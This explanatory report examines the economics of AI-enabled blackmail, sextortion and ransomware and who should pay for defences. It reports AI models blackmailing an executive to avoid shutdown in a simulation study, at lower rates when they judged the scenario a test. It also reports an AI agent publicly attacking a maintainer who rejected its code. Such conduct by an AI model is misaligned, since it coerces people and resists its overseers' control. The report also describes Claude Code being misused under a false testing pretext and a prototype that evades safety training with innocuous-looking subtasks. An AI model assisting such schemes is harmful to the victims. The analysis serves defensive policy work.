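# Who Pays to Make AI-Enabled Blackmail, Sextortion and Ransomware Unprofitable

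## How AI-enabled extortion works

Extortion is the crime of obtaining money or some other benefit by threat. Blackmail is extortion by threatening to reveal something damaging. Much online extortion involves ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. Sextortion is a threat to share sexual images, real or fabricated, unless the victim pays or complies. Criminals now use artificial intelligence (AI) in all of these. The term "AI-enabled coercion" covers any threat made to extract money or compliance in which AI does a substantial part of the work, whether a person directs it or it acts on its own.

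Who should pay for defences depends partly on how these crimes run, because each stage offers a different place to stop them.

### A ransomware attack, from entry to cash-out

Much of what outsiders know about the inner workings of the ransomware business comes from a May 2025 hack of LockBit, a group active since about 2019. The hacker published the database behind LockBit's management panel, and *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) used it to reconstruct the operation, from the intrusion to the movement of the ransom.

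A ransomware intruder first gets in through an exposed remote-access service or with a stolen password. The intruder then gains administrator rights, switches off antivirus software and deletes the recovery copies that Windows keeps automatically. Next, the intruder surveys the network, spreads from machine to machine and uses a dedicated tool to copy selected files to cloud storage. The ransomware runs last, encrypting whatever it can reach and leaving a note.

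A victim with good backups can restore encrypted files without paying, but backups don't stop an attacker from publishing stolen copies. In double extortion, attackers exploit this by demanding payment both to restore the locked data and to keep the stolen copies private. To make the second threat credible, groups run leak sites, web pages where they name victims and publish their data.

LockBit's developers leave most break-ins to affiliates, who lease the software and share the proceeds, an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service. Newcomers can join cheaply. A low-tier programme admitted recruits for $777, and 62 of the 75 user accounts in the leaked database were labelled "newbie". Affiliates also move between groups. One left a rival group, RansomHub, for LockBit and took a victim's data along, and the victim was puzzled to find itself negotiating with LockBit.

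Attackers negotiate with victims in private chats that follow a similar pattern. Castaño and colleagues grouped the attackers' messages from 51 chats by meaning and found recurring moves, including an opening demand, a free test decryption, haggling over price, and threats to destroy or share the data. The attackers read the stolen files before they name a price. Some affiliates pointed to the victim's insurance contract and said the policy would cover the cost, and one cited the victim's bank balance. Some victims complained that their files would not decrypt even after they had paid.

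Victims mostly pay in Bitcoin, though some affiliates offered a discount of around 20% for Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace. The researchers followed 19 payment addresses that had received about 6.8 bitcoin in total. In 16 of them, between 19% and 20% of the money went to an address that the group apparently kept for itself, and the rest presumably went to the affiliate. The researchers could follow the remainder a stage further in eleven cases, and in seven of those it ended up in one of two very large addresses controlled by known cryptocurrency exchanges. The sample is small and covers only a few months of a weakened group's activity, but it shows where the laundering passes through regulated businesses.

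### Sextortion and blackmail

Criminals can commit financial sextortion without breaking into the victim's devices or accounts. The US Justice Department prosecuted two brothers from Lagos, Nigeria, who used a hacked Instagram account in March 2022 to pose as a girl and message Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old in Michigan. They persuaded him to send an intimate picture, then threatened to send it to his family and friends unless he paid $1,000. He paid $300, but they demanded more, and he died by suicide within hours of their first message. In 2024, a US court sentenced each brother to seventeen and a half years in prison. Prosecutors also charged five Americans with laundering money for the wider scheme. The five took victims' payments through ordinary payment apps, kept about a fifth and passed the rest on as bitcoin.

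In sextortion, the offender contacts the victim, wins their trust, obtains an explicit image, threatens to share it, takes payment and then demands more. Almost all of the work is conversation. Offenders can also fake the image, which removes the need to win the victim's trust. In June 2023 the FBI warned that offenders were turning ordinary photographs from social media into explicit fakes and using them for sextortion.

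Criminals who steal an organisation's records can blackmail first the organisation and then the people named in them. In 2020 an extortionist who held the files of some 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, demanded 40 bitcoin from the company. When it did not pay, he began publishing the files, then wrote to patients individually, asking for €200, or €500 from anyone who delayed. Demands that small are worth sending only if writing to each victim costs very little. A Finnish district court convicted a man of the crimes in April 2024.

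### What AI now does

The most detailed public case of AI-run extortion is in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). One criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The report's wording is "potentially affecting", so some of the 17 may not have suffered the full attack. The operator gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, harvested passwords, advised during live intrusions and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools.

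Claude Code also did much of the work that follows a theft. It sorted the stolen files, used the financial records to estimate what each victim might pay, and wrote ransom notes quoting the victim's own figures and the regulations it might have broken. Demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. The operator encrypted nothing and relied entirely on the threat of exposure. For each victim, Claude Code drew up a "profit plan" with several options, one of which was to extort the individuals whose data had been stolen, as in the Vastaamo case. Anthropic banned the accounts and built new detection for this pattern of use, but did not say how many victims paid.

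Most criminals use AI less ambitiously. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% used the model to develop tools, mainly malware, and about 65% used it to hide malicious code from detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move through a victim's network. In the second half of the year, activity shifted slightly towards live operations, with automated data theft rising by 6.2% and phishing falling by 8.6%. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Anthropic devised the scoring method itself, better detection may explain some of the increase, and the sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to classify. It is still the broadest evidence available on which stages of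 an attack criminals delegate to AI.

Sextortion is less well documented in the developers' reports. Anthropic's 2025 cases did include a romance-scam bot powered by AI models. Such a bot has to keep up a warm and plausible conversation with a stranger, which is also how sextortion begins.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory prototype that suggests how much of an attack could run without a person. The program contains no ready-made attack code, only instructions in plain English. Once on a machine, it queries an openly available language model, which writes fresh code to survey the system, pick out sensitive files, and encrypt, steal or destroy them. It then composes a ransom note that refers to the victim's own documents. The code differs on every run, which weakens defences that rely on recognising known malware. The researchers gave the model one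 innocuous-looking task at a time, and it mostly complied without any special tricks to get round its safety training. However, the attacker must already have access to the machine, and the prototype does not spread, negotiate or collect payment.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its account of the threat within three weeks. On 3 November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, but officials had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 24 November the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

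Agentic offensive frameworks are behind the rise in AI-driven attacks. An operator sets a goal, and the software breaks it into steps, runs hacking tools, reads the results and chooses what to try next, against many targets at once. Their makers intended them for authorised security testing. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC judged that they make attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, especially when combined with capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also judged that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them fairly easy to detect for now. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reached a similar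 conclusion about the company's cases from December 2025 to August 2026, under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

Companies in Japan must report breaches of personal information to a national commission. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June 2026, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The count excludes financial and telecommunications firms. Observers think AI played a part in many of these breaches, but the commission's figures do not separate those breaches from the rest.

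A single intrusion at a cloud provider can expose many of its customers, so a steep rise in breach reports may reflect a smaller rise in separate attacks. On 13 November, an attack on one Japanese data service led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026).

On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns, under way since at least October, against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), people still directed the attacks, and the warning gave no count of incidents. Much of the warning concerned ARTEX, a free tool released in July that attackers adopted within weeks. GitHub, which hosted the tool, removed it on 8 October, but a later search found 7,596 newly exposed ARTEX control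 panels, some of them belonging to legitimate researchers. In several attacks, one group linked to China gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

None of these figures measures extortion. The best-documented ARTEX campaigns look like espionage, and a data breach becomes extortion only when someone makes a demand. But extortionists can base their demands on stolen data, and the same frameworks are available to criminals.

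### AI systems that threaten on their own account

In every case so far, a person wanted the money. An AI system pursuing some task or goal could also resort to a threat that nobody asked for.

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 simulation study by Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues at Anthropic, is the main evidence that AI models can resort to blackmail without being told to. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. Emails in the account showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models also blackmailed him when they faced only the threat of replacement, or only a conflict between their goal and the company's. Telling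 the models not to misuse personal information reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

These rates come from a scenario built to elicit blackmail, so they don't measure how often models would blackmail someone in a real workplace. The researchers deliberately closed off gentler options and put the compromising email where the model would find it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on this blackmail test. But newer models are also better at recognising artificial tests, so a zero is weaker evidence about real deployments than it looks.

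Perhaps the closest real incident to blackmail by an AI agent occurred in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent researched him and published a blog post attacking his character and motives. Its anonymous operator later said he had not told it to write the post. The agent did not offer to stay silent in exchange for anything, so this was retaliation rather than blackmail, but it did try to use Shambaugh's reputation to pressure him.

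The agent was trying to get its code accepted, and the simulated models were trying to keep operating. Neither would have received a ransom. Making payment impossible or unprofitable weakens the motive of a criminal who uses AI, but it may not weaken the motive of a system that pursues something else. Defenders have to limit what such a system can reach, detect what it does and make its threats less damaging.

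### What infrastructure means here

Here, "infrastructure" means the shared or private defences against these crimes, except in the phrase "critical infrastructure", which keeps its separate meaning given above. Patching closes the weaknesses attackers use to enter, and detection catches them before they finish copying files. Backups let victims restore encrypted files. Free decryption tools do the same for victims without backups if researchers have broken the ransomware strain or police have seized its keys.

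For sextortion and blackmail, image-removal services limit how far a picture spreads, and victim support helps people resist demands that rely on panic. Reporting systems let investigators link cases from different victims, and payment tracing lets them follow the money towards the exchanges where criminals turn it into cash. A company can buy its own backups, but free decryption tools and reporting systems also help people who paid nothing towards them.

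## When extortion pays and which defences remove the profit

A criminal who cares only about money will attempt extortion when the expected takings exceed the cost. Five quantities decide whether they do:

- *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds and leaves the attacker with something to threaten the victim with
- *p*, the payment rate, which is the share of extorted victims who pay
- *R*, the ransom
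- *V*, the resale value of the stolen data
- *c*, the cost of one attempt, including expected punishment (the penalty multiplied by the chance of arrest)

On average, an attack makes money if

*s*(*pR* + *V*) > *c*

Solving for *p* gives the break-even payment rate, the share of victims who must pay before the attacker covers the costs:

*p*\* = (*c*/*s* − *V*) / *R*

Here *c*/*s* is the cost per successful attack. If one attempt in fifty succeeds, the payment from it has to cover the cost of all fifty.

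The figures below are illustrative. They assume that 2% of attempts succeed and that the stolen data has no resale value.

| Cost per attempt | Ransom | Break-even payment rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $60,000 | over 400%, so never |
| $50 | $60,000 | about 4% |
| $50 | $5,000 | 50% |
| $0.70 | $5,000 | 0.7% |

At $5,000 an attempt, each success costs the attacker $250,000, which loses money even if every victim pays. At $50 an attempt, each success costs $2,500, and the attacker needs only one victim in 24 to pay. A small firm or a household might be able to pay only $5,000, in which case half of such victims would have to pay at $50 an attempt, but only about one in 140 at $0.70.

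Resale value matters more as attacks get cheaper. If the data from one successful attack sells for more than *c*/*s*, attackers profit even if nobody ever pays a ransom. That threshold is $2,500 when each attempt costs $50, but only $35 when it costs $0.70. If the stolen records have even a modest market, persuading or forcing victims to refuse payment can't make an attack that cheap unprofitable.

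The formula is a simplification. *R* should be what the attacker keeps, so it is $48,000 for a LockBit affiliate who gives up a fifth of a $60,000 ransom. The terms also affect one another, since a larger demand usually means fewer victims pay.

### How far AI lowers the cost of an attack

The $0.70 in the table is the model-usage cost of one complete run of Ransomware 3.0, a laboratory prototype. Raz and colleagues counted about 23,000 tokens (the fragments of text that developers bill for) per run and priced them at GPT-5's rates. A small open model would bring the cost close to zero. But the prototype performs only part of an attack, and a real attacker also has to pay for access, dealing with victims and cashing out, so $0.70 is a floor. It is hard to say how much more a real attack costs, because criminal groups don't publish their accounts.

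Some of the missing costs are falling too. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that a language model could use a person's public social media posts to write a fraudulent email tailored to them for $0.002 to $0.004. If only one such email in ten thousand let the attacker in, generating the emails needed for each break-in would cost $20 to $40.

The cost of breaking in through a software flaw is harder to estimate. Language models make it cheaper to read unfamiliar code, guess where it might fail and write tests, and they can work on many programs at once. However, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the price of a dependable attack tool stays above the cost of running the model, because many of the possible flaws a model reports have no value to an attacker.

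The largest saving may be in labour. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) concludes that many organisations with outdated defences, once not worth an attacker's time, will become viable targets. Until now, the hours a skilled person had to spend on each victim limited the number of attacks. An attacker who can hand that work to an AI system can go after many victims at once, which matters most when many become vulnerable on the same day, for instance after a leak of stolen passwords.

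Under the profit condition, smaller ransoms become worth demanding as attempts get cheaper. Suppose again that 2% of attempts succeed and that a quarter of extorted victims pay. If each attempt costs $5,000, the smallest ransom worth demanding is $1 million. At $50 an attempt it is $10,000, and at $0.70 it is $140. The Vastaamo extortionist could send patients €200 demands because he already held their files. Cheap automation could make demands of that size worthwhile even for attackers who start without any files.

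### What AI does to the ransom and the payment rate

AI's effect on the other terms is less certain. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one kind of attack. In their scenario, a gang of about ten people uses a larger group's ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, for ransoms of around $100,000. The experts gave estimates, discussed them and then estimated again.

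They disagreed about whether AI would increase the size of ransoms. Some argued that the size depends mainly on the victim, because attackers already match their demands to a company's size and a larger demand may put the company out of business. Others thought AI could help attackers find more damaging threats, such as harm to hospital patients, and so extract more. Whether AI would persuade more victims to pay was one of the most disputed points, since a model that is good at hacking may not be good at negotiating.

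The researchers also had language models simulate experts. These simulated experts strongly agreed that the victim's finances, backups and insurance limit the ransom. Their answers varied less than the human experts' answers, perhaps because they were less diverse, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people would be.

Bargaining theory gives the same view firmer support. In the model in *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the most an attacker can obtain is the value of the data to the victim or the amount the victim can afford, whichever is lower. AI raises neither amount, but it can help an attacker get closer to the limit, as Claude Code did when it used stolen financial records to estimate what each victim might pay.

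In the model of Zhang and colleagues, victims do best to refuse payment if they have no reason to believe that the attacker will restore their data. Ransomware groups therefore depend on a reputation for restoring data after payment, and publicising cases in which files stayed locked could make other victims less willing to pay.

If AI cuts the cost of an attempt and ransoms stay roughly the same, most of the newly profitable victims will be small. Simulated estimates by Murray and colleagues fit this pattern. As AI improves, more gangs attack small firms and their successful attacks rise sharply, while the number of gangs attacking large firms changes little and successful attacks rise only modestly. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and their benchmark for current AI dates from October 2025.

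Some barriers have little to do with technical skill. The human experts said that a newcomer's main difficulty is getting into an established ransomware group, and that LockBit used to ask affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit. That barrier may be weakening for other reasons, since LockBit later admitted newcomers for far less money.

### What each defence changes

Each defence works by changing one or more terms in the profit condition.

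| Defence | Effect on the attacker | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Lowers *s*, raises *c* | Attackers look for another way in |
| Detection | Lowers *s* and *V* | Must act before the files leave |
| Backups and free decryption tools | Lower *p* and *R* | No help against a threat to publish |
| Holding less sensitive data | Lowers *p*, *R* and *V* | Some records are essential |
| Image removal and victim support | Lower *p* and *R* | Must reach victims within hours |
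| Safeguards on commercial AI models | Raise *c* | Attackers can switch to open models |
| Reporting and payment tracing | Raise *c*, lower the share of *R* that attackers keep | Weak where police do not cooperate |
| Taxes or bans on ransom payments | Lower *p* | No effect on *V* |

No single defence is likely to be enough. A fall in the cost of an attempt from $50 to $0.70 is a factor of about 71, and defences would have to cut expected takings by the same factor to offset it. A backup programme that halved the payment rate would cut takings by only a factor of two.

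However, the effects of defences at different stages multiply, because the attacker has to complete every stage. In Murray and colleagues' scenario, the gang's assumed chances of success without AI are 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 65% for spreading through the network and 80% for doing the damage. The gang therefore has about an 11% chance of completing all five steps. Halving any one of these chances halves the total, and halving all five divides it by 32. If defenders also halved the payment rate and the ransom, they would divide the gang's ransom income by 128. Real defences won't reduce the chances this neatly, since AI also helps attackers at several of these steps, but the calculation suggests that several moderate measures work better than one strong one.

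Low-value extortion is also sensitive to small added costs. If 2% of attempts succeed, a quarter of those victims pay and the ransom is $5,000, an attempt brings in $25 on average. Adding $25 to the cost of each attempt would remove the profit. That would make little difference to a gang that demands $1 million and takes in $5,000 per attempt at the same rates. Measures that slightly raise the cost of every attempt, such as account checks by AI developers, could therefore protect small victims more than large ones.

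### Backups as a shared deterrent

A backup helps its owner, but it can also help others if so many organisations have good backups that attackers give up. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) uses a game-theoretic model to examine when that happens.

In the model, organisations first decide how much effort to put into backups, which roughly means how often they make them. The attacker decides how much effort to spend on attacks and what ransom to demand. Each organisation that the attacker compromises then decides whether to pay. It pays only if

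*r* ≤ *L*/*b*

where *r* is the ransom, *L* is the basic loss from data that the attack destroys for good, and *b* is the organisation's backup effort. An organisation that backs up twice as often loses half as much recent work, so it will pay at most half as much.

The attacker's profit is the ransom multiplied by the expected number of payers, minus the cost of the attack effort and the fixed cost of developing the ransomware. More effort compromises more organisations, but each additional one is harder to compromise. If backups sufficiently reduce the ransom victims will accept, the attacker cannot cover these costs at any level of effort and does not attack.

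Laszka and colleagues modelled a case with 100 identical organisations. When a unit of backup effort costs less than 0.5 (in the model's arbitrary units), organisations acting in their own interest back up enough to deter the attacker. Between 0.5 and 1, they would all be better off if everyone kept up the same effort, but each saves money by cutting back, and the attacker is no longer deterred. Above 1, deterrence costs more than it is worth. The shortfall persisted in the model even when organisations gave future losses almost full weight, so short-sightedness alone doesn't explain it.

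The cost of attacking matters just as much, and AI reduces it. When a unit of attack effort costs more than 15, attackers stay away even if organisations don't coordinate. Between 10 and 15, organisations can deter them by acting together. Below 10, deterrence is unrealistic, although coordinated backups still reduce the damage. When the paper's values are put into its formulas, organisations facing an attack cost of 10 need a backup effort of about 2.9 to keep the attacker out, compared with the 2.1 they would choose to guard against ordinary data loss. At an attack cost of 1, they need 12.5.

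The model covers only locked data, so it probably overstates what backups can achieve against double extortion.

It also shows displacement, the shift of attacks from protected victims to others or from one crime to another. When it splits the organisations into two groups and makes data loss costlier for one, attackers concentrate on that group and the other becomes safer. By the same mechanism, if hospitals improved their backups and universities did not, universities could expect more attacks. The effect is strongest when attackers have to choose where to spend limited effort. An attacker who can try everyone with little effort has less reason to choose, so AI may weaken displacement along with deterrence.

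### When one victim's payment endangers the next

Paying a ransom also creates what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that one party's choice imposes on others who had no say in it. In the University of Kansas's *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers* (2025), information systems researcher Debabrata Dey compares a ransom payment to a paper factory that pollutes a river and leaves the fishermen downstream to bear the cost.

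*Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) considers a criminal who sets one price for many victims. Each person who refuses to pay or backs up their files lowers both the most profitable price and the criminal's profit, which benefits every later victim. But a person who refuses bears the full loss of their files and receives only a tiny part of the benefit.

*Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?* (Dey and Lahiri, 2021) examines whether governments should ban ransom payments, using a model of two firms that face attacks over many periods. In each period, a breached firm can pay the ransom or refuse and accept a larger loss. Every payment raises the chance of a breach for both firms in the next period.

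Take a ransom of $100,000 and a 10% chance of a breach. Suppose each payment adds ten percentage points to both firms' risk in the next period, and a dollar of loss next period counts as 90 cents today. The model then gives these results:

- If refusing costs less than about $110,000, neither firm pays, and a ban changes nothing.
- Between about $110,000 and $111,000, one firm pays and the other refuses. A ban hurts the payer but lowers their combined losses.
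- Between about $111,000 and $122,000, both firms pay, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a ban helps them both.
- Above about $122,000, a ban makes both worse off, because refusing costs them more than the future attacks it would prevent.

A ban helps only within a narrow range, and some real losses fall far outside it. Dey and Lahiri cite the city of Atlanta, which refused to pay $51,000 in 2018 and spent $17 million rebuilding its systems, though paying might not have avoided all of that expense.

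A ban is worthwhile over a wider range of refusal costs when each payment endangers more firms. Under the general formula that Dey and Lahiri published later, five firms with the same risks would benefit from a ban until refusing to pay cost about $182,000. A ransomware group may have thousands of potential victims, which strengthens the case for a ban, but one payment probably adds much less to each victim's risk. The result depends on the size of that increase, which is an assumption in the model rather than a measurement.

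A government could also change the decision with milder measures, such as taxing ransom payments or compensating victims who refuse to pay if they improve their recovery systems. Dey and Lahiri (2025), in *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks*, asked whether such measures would work. "Extortionality" combines "extortion" and "externality".

If attackers keep the ransom fixed, a tax or subsidy can work without a complete ban, but attackers who adjust the ransom strategically can undo the measure. Suppose a victim will pay up to $110,000 in total, and the government puts a 20% tax on a $100,000 ransom. The total becomes $120,000 and the victim refuses. But if the attacker lowers the demand to $90,000, the total is $108,000 and the victim pays. The tax has slightly reduced the attacker's income without preventing the payment. In the full model, the attacker's response can even make victims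 more likely to pay, and *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* concludes that a ban may then be the only remedy.

Real attackers, such as LockBit's haggling affiliates, do adjust their demands, which counts against relying on a tax alone.

A ban still hurts some victims far more than others. When Dey and Lahiri allowed firms to differ and held the ransom fixed, they found that a complete ban could do more harm than good if some firms faced very large losses from refusing to pay. They suggest exempting those firms. Under the profit condition, however, exempt firms would become more attractive targets because they would still pay at a high rate.

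### Why private spending falls short

Suppose a shared reporting system would save each of 100 firms $1,000 a year and cost $20,000 to run. Together the firms would gain $100,000, yet none would pay $20,000 alone. Each would rather free ride, which means enjoying the benefit while the others pay. Security is often a public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they contributed to it.

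The severity of the problem depends on how individual efforts combine. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2002), distinguishes three cases using a walled city. In the total-effort case, all the builders add to a single wall, and safety depends on its strength. In the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height, and attackers come over at the lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls, and safety depends only on the highest.

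Reporting crimes and tracing payments are mainly total-effort defences, because each report adds to what investigators know. Varian shows that when everyone acts alone, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. The total effort is always too small, because that party ignores the benefit to others. Adding more beneficiaries widens the shortfall, because the ideal effort rises with their number while the actual effort stays the same.

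Networks that connect many organisations are closer to the weakest-link case, as the November 2026 attack on a Japanese data service showed. The party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of safety for everyone. Extra spending by the best-protected members achieves nothing, so money does the most good when it goes to the weakest. Varian finds no shortfall if all the members are identical. The problem arises when they differ, for example when a small supplier has access to a large customer's systems.

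A free decryption tool is a best-shot defence because one working tool helps every victim of that ransomware strain, and duplicates add nothing. Ideally, the organisation that can build the tool most cheaply would do so with everyone's support. Without coordination, organisations will wait for whichever one wants the tool most to build it. That organisation may not be the cheapest builder and will still spend too little.

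These differences also affect how the law might make people contribute. In the total-effort case, Varian shows that a fine can produce the right amount of effort if it falls on the party who can prevent failure at the lowest cost and equals everyone else's losses. In the weakest-link case, making one party pay for every failure does not generally work, because safety requires effort from all of them. A court or regulator has to set a standard of care instead, and hold liable only those who fall below it.

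Varian also adds an attacker to the model, and the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. The side with lower costs relative to what it has at stake has the advantage. If that is the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to deter further attacks. If it is the attacker, the defender has to spend as much as possible and still faces attacks. By reducing attackers' costs, AI can give them the advantage, unless it reduces defenders' costs at least as quickly. A small organisation with little to protect and no security staff is likely to lose the advantage early.

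### Hidden and visible protection

Private protection can help or harm people who don't buy it, and the classic evidence comes from car theft. LoJack is a small radio transmitter, hidden in a car, that lets police find the car after a theft. Thieves can't tell from the outside which cars have one, so they can't avoid them. Any fall in the overall theft rate therefore benefits other car owners as well as LoJack's customers.

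The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied the effects of LoJack as it spread from Massachusetts, where it started in 1986, to 12 markets by the end of 1994. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, car theft fell by 50% in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other causes may explain part of these falls. However, Ayres and Levitt found no appreciable change in other crimes, which makes a general decline in crime a less likely explanation and suggests that thieves did not simply switch to other offences.

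*Measuring Positive Externalities From Unobservable Victim Precaution* estimated that in high-crime areas, one more LoJack brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost, and that buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit. Someone who considers only their own share therefore has far too little reason to buy one.

Visible protection can have the opposite effect. According to the working-paper version, a barbed-wire fence or a deadbolt may send the burglar next door. The owner becomes safer partly by putting the neighbour at greater risk, so a subsidy for visible protection that reaches only some households could leave the others worse off.

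Attackers can see some defences against online extortion before they strike, but not others. An attacker who scans the internet can see whether a company has patched its remote-access service and can move on if it has. Offline backups, decoy files that raise an alarm when opened, and arrangements to trace a ransom are much harder to see from outside. By the time attackers discover them, they have already spent most of what the attack costs. If enough organisations have these hidden defences, every attempt becomes less profitable, including attempts against organisations that have none.

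The comparison with LoJack is limited because the transmitter also led police to thieves and to the workshops that dismantled stolen cars, while many extortionists work from countries where arrest is unlikely. Car thieves also risk prison with each theft, but a failed automated attack may cost its operator less than a dollar. Hidden defences will deter such an operator only if they reduce the takings from successful attacks or lead investigators to the money.

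## Who bears the losses and who can afford protection

An organisation's managers and owners decide how much to spend on security, but when security fails, much of the loss falls on patients, taxpayers, workers and customers, who had no say in that decision. Effective security also benefits neighbours, business partners and the attacker's next targets, who don't pay for it. Private spending on security tends to be too low because the people who decide on it bear only some of the losses and receive only some of the benefits.

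### Losses that fall on outsiders

In 2024, ransomware attackers disrupted the IT systems of Synnovis, a pathology service that the NHS runs jointly with a private company. By 26 September, two London hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 elective procedures, according to the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025). The attack also disrupted cancer treatment. The patients had no influence over Synnovis's security, though the NHS had some as a partner.

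In February 2020, an attack on Redcar and Cleveland council, in north-east England, cut about 135,000 people off from online public services and left the council unable to take payments. The council estimated its losses at about £8.7 million, or roughly £64 for each of those people. A council has no shareholders to absorb such a loss, so taxpayers bear it or residents get fewer services.

The haulier KNP became insolvent in September 2023 and blamed a ransomware attack three months earlier. More than 700 people lost their jobs. The company may have had other weaknesses, since it failed so soon after the attack. By law, a company's owners can lose only the money they put in, so they have little reason to insure or defend against losses that fall on the staff.

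An organisation's spending on security also protects others. *Something to Talk About* (Kweon, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found harm to patients at hospitals near the one under attack, because those hospitals suddenly had to take in its emergency cases. Large companies similarly depend on the security of their small suppliers, but in Britain only 48% of large businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers.

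### How often attackers strike

That figure comes from the best source on British organisations, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. Interviewers questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. DSIT's companion volume on education, also titled *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), covers 577 state schools, colleges and universities.

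| Organisation | Any breach or attack in the past year | Ransomware in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Micro businesses (1–9 staff) | 42% | 1% |
| Medium businesses (50–249 staff) | 65% | 3% |
| Large businesses (250 or more staff) | 69% | 7% |
| All charities | 28% | 1% |
| Charities with income of £500,000 or more | 57% | 4% |
| Primary schools | 49% | about 0% |
| Secondary schools | 73% | about 4% |
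| Colleges and universities | 88% and 98% | about 13% |

The right-hand column is more relevant to extortion because the middle column mostly counts fraudulent emails. The right-hand figures include ransomware attacks that failed. For education, they are the breach rate multiplied by the share of breached institutions that reported ransomware, and the figure for colleges and universities is based on only 82 institutions.

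The survey counts only the attacks that organisations noticed and chose to disclose. Small organisations often monitor less, so the true gap between small and large organisations is probably narrower than the table suggests. The Department for Education's *Cyber security and the education sector* gives the same warning about schools, many of which lack the tools to detect an intruder. The survey also leaves out sole traders, councils and NHS bodies, so it has no attack rate for organisations like Redcar council or the London hospitals.

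The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counts the complaints that victims choose to file. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives 3,611 ransomware complaints for 2025, up from 3,156 in 2024. Healthcare organisations filed 460 of the 2025 complaints, more than any other critical infrastructure sector, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare remains top cybercrime target* (2026). Some sectors may report more readily than others, so these counts can't show which sector faces the highest risk.

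Kweon and colleagues cite a rise in reported attacks on US hospitals from 58 in 2018 to 284 in 2024, but write that most hospitals avoid giving details for fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation. When patients do sue, they add, courts commonly seal the documents. The federal government's public list describes breaches of private health information and includes little about delayed or diverted care.

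### What an attack costs

In the UK survey, the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, and the costliest 5% cost at least £4,000 each. But DSIT's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* estimates that a significant attack costs a business almost £195,000 on average, and that the national total is £14.7 billion a year.

These figures measure different things. Most breaches are trivial and a few are ruinous, so a survey of about 2,000 businesses may not include any of the ruinous ones. The UK government's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks*, which produced the £195,000 estimate, makes this criticism. Its own cost data come mainly from American incidents between 2012 and 2021, so they may not fit British firms today.

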